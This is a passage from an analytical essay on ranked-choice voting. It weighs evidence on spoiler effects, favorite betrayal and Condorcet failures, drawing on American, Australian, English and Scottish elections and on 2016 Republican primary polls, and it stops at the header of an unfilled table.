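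Baltz is less favorable to RCV, estimating that a ballot is about as likely to change the winner under RCV as under plurality and inferring that neither rule encourages strategic voting more. The inference is weak because a sincere ballot can also change the winner, and Baltz compares adding a vote for a candidate with not adding it, rather than a sincere ballot with an insincere one. The calculation also treats vote totals in different rounds as unrelated, which Baltz admits is not entirely reasonable. Eggers and Nowacki's comparison is closer to the decision a voter faces.

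### Whether voters desert their favorites

There is much less evidence about what voters do under RCV. Baltz considers it an open question how strategically they vote, and notes that attempts to measure this have not clearly shown that RCV reduces strategic voting. Ballots are of limited use because they don't distinguish a voter who ranks a second choice first from a sincere supporter of that candidate.

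Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people their preferences. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) recruited 104 people in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted alongside three computerized voters and could see those voters' ballots before ranking three or four candidates. The participant would receive $40 if candidate A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and $10 for D.

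Overall, 38.5 percent of RCV ballots swapped the participant's top two candidates, and only 20 percent were fully sincere. Participants had passed a test on how the count worked, so they weren't simply confused about the rules. But they seem to have swapped without working out whether it would help.

Two of the three-candidate elections show this well. In both, one computerized voter ranked B first and two ranked C first, so a sincere participant would leave A and B tied for last place. They differed only in the computerized voters' lower rankings:

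| Computerized ballots | Average payoff if sincere | Average payoff if swapped | Share who swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A, C-A-B, C-B-A | $22.50 | $25.00 | 39.4% |
| B-A-C, C-A-B, C-A-B | $27.50 | $25.00 | 35.6% |

In the top row, A would lose a final round against C, so ranking B first was better. In the bottom row, A had an even chance against C, so a sincere ballot was better. Nearly as many people swapped when it cost them money as when it earned them money. Under the Borda count, a simpler rule that gives candidates points for each ranking, 52 percent swapped in the top row and 10 percent in the bottom row.

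Participants also had trouble learning. Dellis and Kröger showed them the result and had them vote again in the same situation. Among participants who cast one of the best possible ballots the first time, only 61 percent did so again under RCV, compared with 92 percent under Borda. Many of the good initial ballots under RCV were therefore probably luck.

Dellis and Kröger chose situations in which a single ballot could change the result, and swapping was the right choice in half of them. A voter in a large election sees no one else's ballot and is very unlikely to decide the result, so the 38.5 percent figure is not an estimate of how many real voters desert their favorites.

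An earlier experiment found more sincere voting. In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (2010), Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues had people vote under several rules, including the single transferable vote, which is the same as RCV when there is one winner. They concluded that people voted strategically when the calculation was easy, as in a single-round choose-one election, but sincerely under the more complicated ranked count. These elections had 21 or 63 voters, so participants had less reason than in the Canadian experiment to think their own ballot would matter. However, Dellis and Kröger point out that these participants also reversed one pair of candidates on average.

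Both experiments suggest that people struggle to find the best strategy under RCV. They give different answers about what people do instead.

### Alaska's second chance

Graham-Squire and McCune think the August 2022 Alaska election is the only one in their data where voters might have worked out beforehand that they should switch. It had just three candidates, Palin was nationally known and polarizing, and they describe the Democrat, Peltola, as moderate. In their view, Palin supporters who wanted a Republican to win could probably have foreseen that Palin would lose to Peltola and that Begich was their only hope.

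That would have been harder to see before the election than after it. Palin received 48.5 percent of the votes in the final round, so it wasn't foolish to think she could win. Her supporters also had to decide how much they cared about electing any Republican, and more than a third of them ranked neither of her rivals.

When the three ran again in November, voters had much better information, because the August results had shown who was likely to beat whom. Yet Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as evidence that few voters reacted strategically.

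This evidence is useful but limited. Turnout was higher in November, so the two totals come from different groups of voters, and people switching in opposite directions could have canceled each other out. Deserting Palin also would not have elected Begich in November, because Peltola would have beaten him too. Still, Palin's voters mostly stayed loyal after an election in which ranking her first had helped prevent many of them from getting their second choice.

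### Favorite betrayal and two-party voting

Critics of RCV argue that even an occasional reason not to rank a favorite first helps keep the two main parties in power. In Bruenig's example, Green voters can safely rank the Green first while the party is weak, but have to reconsider just as it starts to threaten the Democrats. If enough of them then rank the Democrat first, the Greens never replace the Democrats.

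STAR Voting, a campaign for a rule that uses rated ballots, argues more broadly that RCV helps the major parties by removing minor parties' power to spoil elections, which they could otherwise use to demand policy changes. A centrist third party can also lose through a center squeeze. The campaign points to Australia, where the lower house is still largely a contest between two parties after a century of RCV.

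The Australian example doesn't show that voters desert their favorites. A small party may fail to win single-seat elections simply because most voters prefer someone else. STAR Voting itself argues that American independents are too divided to unite behind one candidate, which would hurt them even if everyone voted sincerely.

In Burlington and Alaska, RCV eliminated a candidate who would have beaten both finalists head-to-head. The campaign also lists Pierce County as such an election, but the ballots there show that Goings would have lost to McCarthy by more than 14,000 votes.

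Supporters of RCV reply that the problem is rare, as Rob Richie of FairVote wrote to Bruenig, and the 3.8 percent rate supports them. Graham-Squire and McCune add that voters could rarely recognize in time that they would gain by not ranking their favorite first. In Pierce County, Bunney's supporters would have had to predict that Bunney would lose to McCarthy, that Goings could overtake McCarthy with their help, and that not too many of them would switch.

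Plurality also gives voters much more reason than RCV does to desert minor parties. Green-Armytage suggests that this frequent incentive to desert, together with the pressure on similar candidates to withdraw, may explain much of Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to produce two dominant parties. If so, RCV should weaken two-party voting, though perhaps not enough to end it.

But a low average rate doesn't fully answer the critics, who worry about elections with a strong third party, which American elections seldom have. Burlington had one, and two of the 182 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's data were held there. In one of those two, some voters could have gained from favorite betrayal. Two elections are far too few to estimate a rate, but the national average mostly reflects places where the problem was less likely to arise.

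Because it is hard to foresee when deserting a favorite would help, voters have little reason to do it on purpose, but they also can't always be sure that staying loyal is safe. If they fall back on habits learned under plurality, they may abandon a strong third-party candidate even when that candidate could win. Dellis and Kröger's participants often made this kind of mistake. Alaska's voters in November 2022 seem to have been much more willing to stay with their favorites.

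## How often spoilers occur in real ranked-choice elections

Spoilers changed the winner in three (1.6 percent) of the 182 American RCV elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied. These were the Burlington, Minneapolis Ward 2 and Alaska races described earlier. The Condorcet winner lost in Burlington and Alaska, which is 1.1 percent of the 181 elections that had one. In the other 179, the RCV winner would have beaten every rival head-to-head.

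Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 182 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 5 percent.

### What the search could miss

A program can easily check whether a Condorcet winner lost, because it only has to compare the candidates in pairs. Finding every spoiler under Graham-Squire and McCune's group definition takes much longer. With 35 candidates, as in the 2013 Minneapolis mayoral race, there are billions of possible groups.

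Graham-Squire and McCune removed each loser individually in all 182 elections. In large fields, the only groups they removed were pairs. If more than 12 candidates ran, they also ran the RCV count until ten remained and then searched that smaller election.

They could therefore have missed an election in which the result changes only when three or more losers leave together. Any such election would be unusual, because the Condorcet winner would have won the full race but lost in a smaller field. Missing one wouldn't affect the test used here, which removes one loser at a time.

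### Elections since 2022

A larger and more recent count by FairVote covers more than 400 single-winner RCV elections since 2004 with enough public ballot data to check for a Condorcet winner. FairVote found that a Condorcet winner lost only in Burlington and Alaska. Two other elections, the Minneapolis race and a 2022 school board race in Oakland, had no Condorcet winner.

All four of these elections had a spoiler effect by the group definition, so the rate is about 1 percent. That is lower than 1.6 percent mainly because FairVote includes races that ended in the first round. About 40 percent of American RCV races with three or more candidates end that way. If the same share applies here, about 240 of the 400 went past the first round, and four out of 240 is 1.7 percent. The newer elections have hardly changed the rate. FairVote campaigns for RCV, but its figures agree with those of academic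 researchers. Four is a minimum because FairVote did not look for spoilers in races that the Condorcet winner won.

Studies that include other countries have similar findings. In almost 200 foreign RCV races, the Condorcet winner almost always won, according to an article whose abstract appeared on Election Law Blog. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analyzed about 4,000 ranked elections, including some 2,000 political ones from the United States, Australia and Scotland, and found that RCV and Condorcet rules overwhelmingly elected the same candidates. In an article about that study, Volić, Schultz and McCune say that cases like Alaska's occur less than 1 percent of the time.

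### The same ballots under plurality

McCune and Wilson compared plurality with RCV in a 2023 study of 170 American elections, most of which are also among the 182. Two of the 170 (1.2 percent) had a spoiler under RCV, according to Graham-Squire and McCune. McCune and Wilson also created new elections by drawing ballots at random from real ones, and again found low rates. Miller reports that spoilers were considerably less frequent under RCV than under plurality.

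Resampling of this kind tests whether a result depends on who happened to vote, but it can't show what would happen with a stronger third candidate, because redrawing the ballots from a landslide usually produces another landslide.

Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) removed losing candidates from the ballots of 444 elections held by governments and large organizations. Their paper, *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, reports 29 spoilers under plurality (6.5 percent) and five under RCV (1.1 percent). They counted spoiler candidates rather than elections, so an election with two mutual spoilers may count twice. That probably exaggerates the plurality rate more than the RCV rate, because three-candidate RCV races can't have mutual spoilers. They assumed that everyone's plurality vote would go to their first choice.

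A spoiler rate of about 6 percent under plurality fits FairVote's records. In 31 of 487 American RCV races, the winner was not the candidate with the most first choices. Nearly all the RCV winners with available ballot data were also Condorcet winners. In most of these 31 races, therefore, plurality would have elected someone who loses head-to-head to the actual winner, so some group of losing candidates would have been spoilers.

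Volić and colleagues write that plurality produced a spoiler "up to 15 times more often" than RCV, the largest difference across their comparisons. In Calia and colleagues' data, the ratio is closer to six.

### Weak winners in the United States and Australia

Leaving ties aside, RCV can't elect the candidate with the fewest first choices or one who would lose every head-to-head comparison. In their 2026 paper, McCune and Wilson checked whether it ever elects the weakest candidate by other measures, using 401 American and 325 Australian elections. They ran each RCV count until three candidates remained and then looked for the weakest of the three.

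One of their measures was the Borda score, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Another was the Bucklin score, which is usually the number of first and second choices combined when no candidate has a first-choice majority. They also counted last-place votes, but first filled in the ballots that ranked only one candidate. If 60 percent of A's supporters who ranked a second candidate chose B and 40 percent chose C, they assigned second choices to the ballots that ranked only A in the same proportions.

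| RCV winner had the | US, ballots as cast | US, ballots filled in | Australia, ballots as cast | Australia, ballots filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Borda score | 0 to 0.25% | 0.25% | 0 to 0.62% | 0.31% |
| Lowest Bucklin score | 0.50% | 2.24% | 0% | 3.38% |
| Most last-place votes | Not measured | 2.74% | Not measured | 5.85% |

The ranges for the Borda score reflect different ways of awarding points to candidates whom a voter left off.

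On the ballots as cast, the Minneapolis race and a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, were the only American elections with a weak winner by any of these measures. In Moab, RCV did not select the Condorcet winner, which McCune and Wilson consider a center squeeze. The city was filling more than one seat, which is presumably why the race isn't in the single-winner counts.

They found another center squeeze in the 2021 race for mayor of Hunters Hill, Australia. But in a 2015 state election in Lismore, also in Australia, the winner had the lowest score by one version of the Borda count despite being the Condorcet winner. So a winner's weakness by one of these measures doesn't prove that there was a spoiler.

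### What incomplete ballots leave out

Filling in the ballots raised the number of winners with the lowest Bucklin score from two to nine in the United States and from none to 11 in Australia. Nobody knows whether voters who ranked only one candidate would have ranked the others in those proportions, but the increase suggests the low rates partly reflect missing rankings.

Across 430 elections, Calia and colleagues found that 42 percent of voters ranked only one candidate. If everyone did that, plurality, RCV and Condorcet rules would always elect the same person, and the ballots would never reveal a spoiler.

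In a 2026 study cited by FairVote, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson examined more than 100 American elections and found that completing exhausted ballots would be very unlikely to change the winners. This is good evidence about ballots that dropped out of the count. But in a three-candidate race, the rankings needed to identify a spoiler come from the runner-up's supporters, whose ballots never become exhausted. In Alaska, for example, the ballots that ranked only Palin stayed in the count until the end.

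The simulations by McCune and colleagues also show how much the missing rankings matter. They ran 100,000 elections for each state under each set of assumptions and measured how far the winners were from the median voter. In a polarized version of Michigan with four candidates, when everyone ranked all four, RCV winners averaged 41 percent farther from the median than Condorcet winners. (Elsewhere the paper gives this gap as 32 percent.) The gap disappeared when voters ranked only candidates within about a quarter of the political spectrum from themselves.

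This doesn't mean incomplete ballots make RCV better at electing moderates, because part of the change came from Condorcet winners becoming less moderate. In three-candidate elections in a polarized version of Alaska, their average distance from the median rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent of the spectrum's length under the assumptions McCune and colleagues call most realistic. Those assumptions allowed voters to skip candidates, stay home and misjudge where candidates stood. A moderate whom most voters would prefer in a two-way race may not be the Condorcet winner on the ballots they fill in, so counts based on real ballots will miss some of these cases.

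### Why most races have no spoiler

Many elections aren't close enough for the counting rule to matter. Calia and colleagues' data include the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after his last rival had withdrawn. They compared RCV with another ranked rule, the Baldwin method, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. The two rules gave different results in 25 of 430 elections, most of them among the closest in the data.

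Graham-Squire and McCune partly avoid this problem by excluding races with a first-round majority. But a race can go to a second round because the leader has 48 percent and several minor candidates share the rest, and RCV handles such races well. FairVote found that the first-choice leader won 89 percent of 290 American races that went beyond the first round.

The 182 elections also come from a narrow range of places, with 120 held in New York City, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland. New York's were party primaries, and the others were mostly city races in which one party's supporters dominate. Such contests rarely have three candidates with large, separate followings, and neither do general elections between two major parties.

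Burlington and Alaska, where strong third candidates are more likely, had two spoiled elections out of 15, compared with one out of 167 everywhere else. The national average is therefore a poor guide to such places. But 13 percent is not a reliable estimate of their rate either, since Burlington and Alaska stand out partly because of those two spoiled elections.

Scottish council elections, which usually have several competitive parties, also have a higher rate. Brubach and colleagues found spoiler effects in 49 of 999, or 4.9 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable because these elections use a version of ranked-choice voting that fills several seats, which gives a removed candidate more ways to affect the result. The number fell to 24 with a different method of transferring votes.

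The rate is also low because ballots exist only for the candidates who ran. Someone who fears splitting the vote may stay out, and a party may pressure one of two similar candidates to withdraw. Those decisions remove some of the races most likely to have a spoiler. If RCV makes such candidates feel safer about running, its spoiler rate could rise as more places adopt it. FairVote quotes the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy as saying that candidates' behavior makes it unclear how often RCV would fail to elect the Condorcet winner if more places adopted it.

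### Why simulations give higher rates

Bad outcomes are often far more common in simulated elections than in real ones. When McCune and Wilson simulated voters clustered at opposite ends of two separate issues, RCV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12.1 percent of elections, compared with 0.25 percent on the filled-in American ballots. When voters clustered around the middle of a single left-right line, the rate was 1.7 percent. In simulations by Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025), published in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, plurality and RCV ranked at the bottom on every measure they analyzed.

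If three candidates stand at random points on the line in the earlier center-squeeze example, where voters are evenly spread, a spoiler occurs in 7 out of 36 elections, or 19 percent. The candidate nearest the midpoint is always the Condorcet winner. If that candidate is the leftmost or rightmost of the three, more than half the voters rank them first, and they win immediately. A spoiler therefore occurs only when the candidate between the other two is nearest the midpoint and has the fewest first choices.

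That is about 12 times the rate in the 182 American elections, and the model's assumptions explain much of the difference. Parties don't choose candidates at random, and candidates can move toward the voters they need. Two random candidates also have a fair chance of standing on opposite sides of a third and each drawing enough support to eliminate the third. In real elections, three candidates seldom all have the money and attention to compete equally. The model also assumes that every ballot is complete and that voters care only about their distance from each candidate.

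Simulations are still useful for showing which conditions make spoilers more likely. They are a poor guide to how often those conditions arise.

### A race with three strong candidates

A city deciding whether to adopt RCV for all its offices can reasonably start from a spoiler rate of 1 or 2 percent. But Graham-Squire and McCune caution that even one failure can have large consequences. Burlington repealed RCV after one, and Maine uses RCV to award its presidential electoral votes. Someone facing a race with three strong candidates needs a different figure, the rate of spoilers in such races.

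The best evidence comes from England. Miller examined 2,642 constituency elections between 1992 and 2010, nearly all of them contests between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. The elections used plurality, so Miller estimated second choices from national surveys and applied the same proportions in every constituency. A spoiler appeared in 11.3 percent of the elections under plurality and 4.6 percent under RCV. The rates rose steeply with the strength of the third-place candidate:

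| Third-place candidate's share of first choices | Spoiler rate under plurality | Spoiler rate under RCV |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 7% | None | None |
| About 10 to 25% | About 5 to 15% | About 1 to 8% |
| Above about 25% | Well above 50% | 50% or more |

RCV's advantage is much smaller in the closest races. But a center squeeze was especially likely in England, because most Labour and Conservative voters had the Liberal Democrats, the party between them, as their second choice. Under RCV, Conservatives were spoilers in 2.8 percent of constituencies, Labour candidates in 1.7 percent, and Liberal Democrats in none. Some voters had probably also already switched their votes away from their favorites, and second choices surely varied from place to place.

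The evenly spread model gives a somewhat lower rate. When all three candidates have more than a quarter of first choices, there is a spoiler in 10 out of 27 elections, or 37 percent. Nobody can have a majority in such a race, so the candidate between the other two is always the Condorcet winner, and there is a spoiler whenever that candidate finishes last.

American ballots don't give a direct estimate, but they do set some limits. Graham-Squire and McCune published the final three-candidate counts for five elections, and in all of them the third-place candidate had more than a quarter of the votes:

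| Election | Third-place share with three candidates left | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | 31.4% | Yes |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | 29.6% | No |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 28.9% | Yes |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | 28.5% | Yes |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 26.9% | No |

Three out of five is far too high as a general rate, because Graham-Squire and McCune published these counts to illustrate RCV's problems. These three were the only spoiled elections among the 182, so the spoiler rate for races this close among the top three depends on how many such races there were. The rate would be 17 percent if there were 18 and 8 percent if there were 36. It would reach a third only if there were nine or fewer.

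The estimated chance of a spoiler in an American race with three strong candidates is therefore roughly between one in ten and one in three, many times the overall average. The risk could reach one in two if the weakest of the three is a moderate whom most supporters of the other two rank second. It is much lower if the likely third-place candidate would lose to both of the others. A poll matching that candidate head-to-head against each rival would be more useful than any of these averages.

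## The 2016 Republican primaries

Donald Trump won the 2016 Republican presidential nomination from a field of seventeen candidates. A common explanation is that most Republicans opposed Trump but divided their votes among several strong rivals. Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, warned of this when he left the race in September 2015 and urged others to leave too. As the field narrowed, people began to call the remaining rivals spoilers for one another. In *Don't Blame The 'Spoilers'*, Palmer imagined party elders accusing John Kasich of spoiling the race for Marco Rubio, and Ted Cruz answering that Rubio was the real spoiler.

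The explanation works only if at least one rival would have beaten Trump head-to-head. It also depends on how states turned votes into delegates, because delegates choose the nominee.

### How pluralities became a delegate lead

Trump did not win a majority of the vote in any of the first 33 states. Richie, Oestericher and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons from the Use of Ranked Choice Voting in American Presidential Primaries*, report that he received 38 percent of the votes in those states but 47 percent of the delegates. Strictly proportional rules would have given him about 38 percent of the delegates, so about a fifth of his delegates at that stage came from rules that favored the leader.

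Vote splitting does little immediate harm under strictly proportional rules. Three rivals who together win 62 percent of the vote get 62 percent of the delegates, enough to deny the leader the nomination at the convention if they can agree on a candidate. Under a winner-take-all rule, they would get none. In 2016, 28 states awarded at least some of their delegates to the plurality winner of the state or of a congressional district. Douglas, Richie and Louthen note in *Simulating Instant Runoff Flips Most Donald Trump Primary Victories* that Trump took all 50 of South Carolina's delegates with less than a third of the vote.

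States that awarded delegates proportionally could also favor the leader if they required a minimum share of the vote to win any. Suppose four candidates get 40, 30, 18 and 12 percent in a state that gives delegates only to candidates above 20 percent. The leader then receives 40/70, or 57 percent, of the delegates. In Georgia, Trump won a majority of the delegates with less than 39 percent of the vote.

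From March 15, party rules let more states award all their delegates to the winner. Early that month, an analysis quoted by Political Wire (2016) predicted that Trump could then win lopsided delegate margins with a minority of the vote. By March 24 he had 739 delegates, 274 more than Cruz, according to *Most Republican Voters Disagree With the Plan to Stop Trump* (Groden, 2016). Over the whole primary season, he won nearly 60 percent of the pledged delegates with just under 45 percent of the vote.

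Early wins also bring attention and make a candidate look likely to win. Richie and colleagues cite research on the 2008 Iowa caucuses, where Barack Obama's victory persuaded people elsewhere that he could win the nomination. That belief was the best predictor of who voted for him later. On Super Tuesday, March 1, 2016, all 11 states divided their delegates in some proportional way, so finishing first in seven of them helped Trump mainly through publicity. In a Bloomberg poll that Groden describes, 63 percent of those who had voted or planned to vote in the Republican primaries and caucuses said the candidate with the most delegates should be the nominee, even without a majority.

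These rules exaggerate any leader's advantage, so a large delegate lead doesn't prove that rivals split the vote. Florida was the largest winner-take-all state. Rubio, a senator from the state, trailed Trump there by 23 points in a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2016). A late February poll suggests that Trump would have beaten Rubio there one-on-one, 52 percent to 38.

### FairVote's simulations

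Most of the evidence that RCV would have stopped Trump comes from FairVote, which campaigns for RCV. Richie and the three colleagues who wrote the 2021 article with him all worked there.

They rely partly on a poll that FairVote ran with the College of William and Mary and the polling company YouGov. Otis (2016), in *National Poll Highlights What Republican Voters Really Think*, describes it as an online survey of 1,000 Republican and independent voters, conducted from January 21 to 25 and from February 4 to 8. More than 90 percent of respondents ranked all 11 candidates.

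Trump had the most first choices (37 percent) and the most last choices (22 percent), but only about 10 percent of second choices. According to FairVote's *Ranked Choice Poll of GOP Voters Yields Insights*, 34.7 percent of Rubio's supporters ranked Cruz second and only 7.9 percent ranked Trump second. In the simulated RCV count, Rubio finished third, and his votes helped Cruz beat Trump 51 percent to 49.

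With 1,000 respondents, a two-point lead is well within the sampling error, so this result is effectively a tie. Richie and colleagues call the sample nationally representative, but The Prospector (2016), a student newspaper, called the poll non-scientific because its respondents had volunteered.

Richie collected 18 national and state polls from late November 2015 to late February 2016 for FairVote's *Without an Instant Runoff, Trump Favored to Win GOP Nomination*. Cruz, Rubio or both led Trump head-to-head in 11 of them, and Trump led every rival tested in the other seven.

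Douglas and colleagues then simulated RCV counts for the Super Tuesday states. They began with the actual votes and estimated second choices from two polls, one in North Carolina and one in South Carolina. This is their count for Georgia:

| Candidate | First round | Second round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 38.8% | 42.6% | 48.9% |
| Rubio | 24.4% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Cruz | 23.6% | 26.8% | Eliminated |
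| All others | 13.1% | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Rubio's victory depends heavily on the estimated transfers. He gets about 76 percent of Cruz's votes in the final round, while Trump gets 24 percent. Trump would have won with just over 27 percent of them.

The simulation also assumes that every Cruz ballot counts for one of the finalists. If 16 percent of Cruz's voters had ranked neither Rubio nor Trump, and the rest had split in the same proportions, Trump would have won. In Alaska's August 2022 election, 36 percent of Palin's voters ranked neither of her main rivals.

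In the simulation by Douglas and colleagues, Cruz won four of the 11 states, Rubio three and Trump two, with toss-ups in Tennessee and Vermont. Trump had won seven of the 11 under plurality, so the simulation reversed three of his wins and put two more in doubt. Despite the article's title, that is not clearly most of his victories.

They also estimated that Rubio would have won South Carolina by nearly nine points in the final round. But Trump led Rubio there by 46 percent to 45 in one of the two polls they used, taken less than a week before the primary. Voters may have moved toward Rubio in the last few days, but the discrepancy suggests that the state results are rough. Applying the second choices of voters in the Carolinas to Alaska or Minnesota is even harder to justify.

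### A near tie before New Hampshire

Trump received less than half the vote in each of the first 17 states he won. The Nobel-winning economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen therefore argued, in *How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump* (2016), that several of his opponents might well have beaten him one-on-one. They proposed ranked ballots and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

Maskin and Sen show that Trump could have lost under majority rule, but not that he probably would have. They cite no polls of second choices, and some Kasich voters may have preferred Trump to Cruz. HuffPost's *How Majority Rule Wouldn't Have Done Anything* also raises the fair objection that voters choose delegates state by state, so a new counting rule might not have changed the nominee.

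In *Trump is not a (Condorcet) loser!*, Woon, Craig and colleagues (2018) looked for the missing preferences. A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses head-to-head to every rival. The researchers surveyed 755 likely Republican primary voters online between January 21 and February 8, 2016, nearly the same dates as FairVote's poll. Some respondents compared the candidates in pairs and others ranked them, and both groups could say they liked two candidates equally. The researchers also used 440 Republicans' ratings of the candidates from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey.

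Trump led Cruz by 47.6 to 46.4 percent in the online survey and by 50.6 to 43.9 percent in the ANES data. His leads over Rubio were similar. Woon and colleagues concluded that no rival could have beaten Trump once the primaries began, and that he did not win simply because Republicans split their votes.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Woon and colleagues count a candidate as beaten only if more than half of all respondents, including those with no preference, prefer the rival. Among the 469 people who compared candidates in pairs, Cruz led Trump by 46.5 percent to 45.0 and Rubio led him by 47.8 to 45.0, but under this rule both results count as ties. The differences are too small to show whether either rival was ahead of Trump.

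Weighting the online sample to match Republican voters by age, sex, education and income produced the result most favorable to Trump, who led Cruz by 55.6 percent to 37.6 percent. But only 20 of the 755 respondents were 65 or older, so those few people represented a large part of the party in the weighted result.

FairVote's poll and this study disagree less than their titles suggest, and differ mainly in how they describe a close race. Among people with a preference, Trump had 49 percent against Cruz in FairVote's poll, 50.7 percent in the unweighted online survey and 53.1 percent in the ANES data.

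### Conflicting polls in March

Polls from early March were worse for Trump. In ABC News/Washington Post's *Trump Hits a Wall Within the GOP* (2016), he trailed Cruz by 54 percent to 41 and Rubio by 51 to 45, though Rubio's lead was not statistically significant. In an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll from the same four days, Cruz and Kasich each led him by 57 percent to 40. The Kasich campaign publicized these figures in *New NBC/WSJ Poll Shows Kasich Making Huge National Gains* (2016).

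*Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) used March polls to argue that at least one rival could have beaten Trump head-to-head. The version published in 2018 under the same title suggests that he might have lost to every rival.

Two weeks later, Trump led both remaining rivals after the pollsters added second choices, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Kasich, Sanders Trail in Primaries, Lead in November* (2016). Rubio had left the race after losing Florida on March 15. In each pair of figures below, Trump's percentage comes first.

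| Survey | How it compared two candidates | Against Cruz | Against Rubio | Against Kasich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVote, January 21 to February 8 | Full rankings | 49–51 | 54–46 | Not reported |
| Woon and colleagues, online, January 21 to February 8 | Pairs or rankings, with ties allowed | 48–46 | 48–47 | Not tested |
| Woon and colleagues, ANES, January 22 to 28 | Separate ratings | 51–44 | 51–45 | Not tested |
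| ABC News/Washington Post, March 3 to 6 | Direct question about two names | 41–54 | 45–51 | Not tested |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal, March 3 to 6 | Hypothetical two-way race | 40–57 | Not given here | 40–57 |
| Quinnipiac, March 16 to 21 | First choices plus second choices | 46–37 | Had withdrawn | 56–25 |

Woon and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between their results and Kurrild-Klitgaard's. One is that the March pollsters did not offer "no preference" as an answer, so indifferent respondents may have picked Trump's opponent. This can't explain much of the difference, because only 6 percent of Woon and colleagues' online respondents were indifferent between Trump and Cruz. Giving all of them to Cruz would put him ahead by about five points, compared with 13 in the ABC News/Washington Post poll.

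They also suspect that the NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll was an outlier, which is a more persuasive explanation. The poll sampled 397 Republican primary voters, of whom 30 percent backed Trump and 27 percent backed Cruz, according to TheBlaze's *New National WSJ/NBC News Poll Illuminates State of GOP Field* (2016). Across ten polls from around that time, Trump averaged 40.4 percent and Cruz 22.2.

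Trump's support was also low in the ABC News/Washington Post poll, at 34 percent. Among respondents who supported neither Trump nor Cruz, 72 percent preferred Cruz in a two-way race and 17 percent preferred Trump. Applying those proportions to the ten-poll averages gives Cruz a lead of about 49 percent to 47. Much of the apparent change since January may therefore come from differences in how many Trump supporters each pollster happened to reach.

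Question wording matters more for the Quinnipiac result. ABC's pollsters named two candidates and asked people to choose, and only 5 percent chose neither. Quinnipiac asked Kasich's supporters for a second choice, and 17 percent of the whole sample were undecided or wanted someone else. Cruz could have caught Trump only by winning more than three-quarters of that group. Kasich couldn't have caught Trump, who already had 56 percent against him.

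On March 23, FairVote's Richie wrote in *Trump Moves into Majority Position in GOP Nomination Contest* that Trump would now probably win nationally against either remaining opponent. Richie thought months of plurality polls and victories had persuaded Republicans that Trump was a winner, and suspected that Cruz or Rubio would have been the nominee if every state had used RCV from the start. The timing fits that explanation, but Rubio's withdrawal also forced many voters to choose again, and polls can't separate the two effects.

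Exit polls from March 15 provided some of the most direct evidence of vote splitting. Pollsters asked some voters to choose between Trump and one rival. Cruz led Trump head-to-head in Missouri and North Carolina, according to preliminary results in Good Morning America's *Mini Super Tuesday Republican Exit Poll Analysis*. Yet Trump won North Carolina and led Cruz in Missouri by a little more than 1,700 votes the next morning, according to *It's a 3-Man Race for the GOP Nomination* (Irwin, 2016). In the same exit polls, Trump led Rubio in all three states where pollsters asked, including Florida.

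The surveys suggest that Trump and Cruz were close nationally until at least early March. Trump probably won some states because his opponents split the vote. The evidence does not show that a stable majority of Republicans preferred any one rival to him.

### Which rivals were spoilers

The removal test used here takes out one loser at a time, which makes it harder to identify a spoiler. In the ABC News/Washington Post poll, first choices were 34 percent for Trump, 25 for Cruz, 18 for Rubio and 13 for Kasich. Without Rubio in the race, Cruz would have overtaken Trump only if his share of Rubio's supporters exceeded Trump's by more than 50 percentage points. Easley (2016) reports in *Rubio's Loss Is Cruz's Gain in GOP Race, Polling Shows* that 47 percent of 412 Rubio supporters in another poll named Cruz as their second choice. At that rate, Cruz would have finished just behind Trump even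 if none of Rubio's other supporters had gone to Trump.

With only Kasich removed, Cruz would have needed a net lean toward him of more than 69 percent among Kasich's supporters. In FairVote's earlier poll, 31.0 percent of them ranked Cruz second and 5.8 percent ranked Trump second, a net lean of about 25 percent.

On these national figures, therefore, neither Rubio nor Kasich was individually a spoiler, although Cruz led Trump by 13 points when both were gone. The group version of the test would catch this case, which also helps explain why each candidate could plausibly deny being the problem.

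After Rubio left, Kasich was the only possible spoiler between Trump and Cruz. Fox News (2016) had Trump ahead of Cruz by 41 percent to 38 in late March, with Kasich on 17. To catch Trump, Cruz would have needed a net lean of about 18 percent among Kasich's voters. The Quinnipiac poll implies that the lean was about 31 percent, so Kasich would pass the removal test in the Fox poll. But Trump led by at least 12 points in the five other national polls that Richie listed that week. In Quinnipiac's own poll, Cruz would have needed a lean of almost 88 percent.

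Some states were much closer. Trump's lead over Cruz in Missouri was so small that Cruz would have won if either Kasich or Rubio had not run and that candidate's voters had even slightly favored Cruz over Trump. Either may therefore have been a spoiler there.

### Who would have survived a ranked-choice count

Suppose Trump, Cruz and Rubio are the last three candidates in an RCV count, and Trump reaches the final round. If both rivals would beat him head-to-head, he loses no matter which of them survives. If neither would, he wins. If only one would, the result depends on whether the count eliminates that candidate first.

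FairVote's collection includes polls of all three kinds. The first two columns of figures show how respondents would have voted if only these three candidates were running and which candidates led Trump head-to-head.

| Poll, 2016 | Three-way race | Ahead of Trump head-to-head | Likely RCV winner |
|---|---|---|---|
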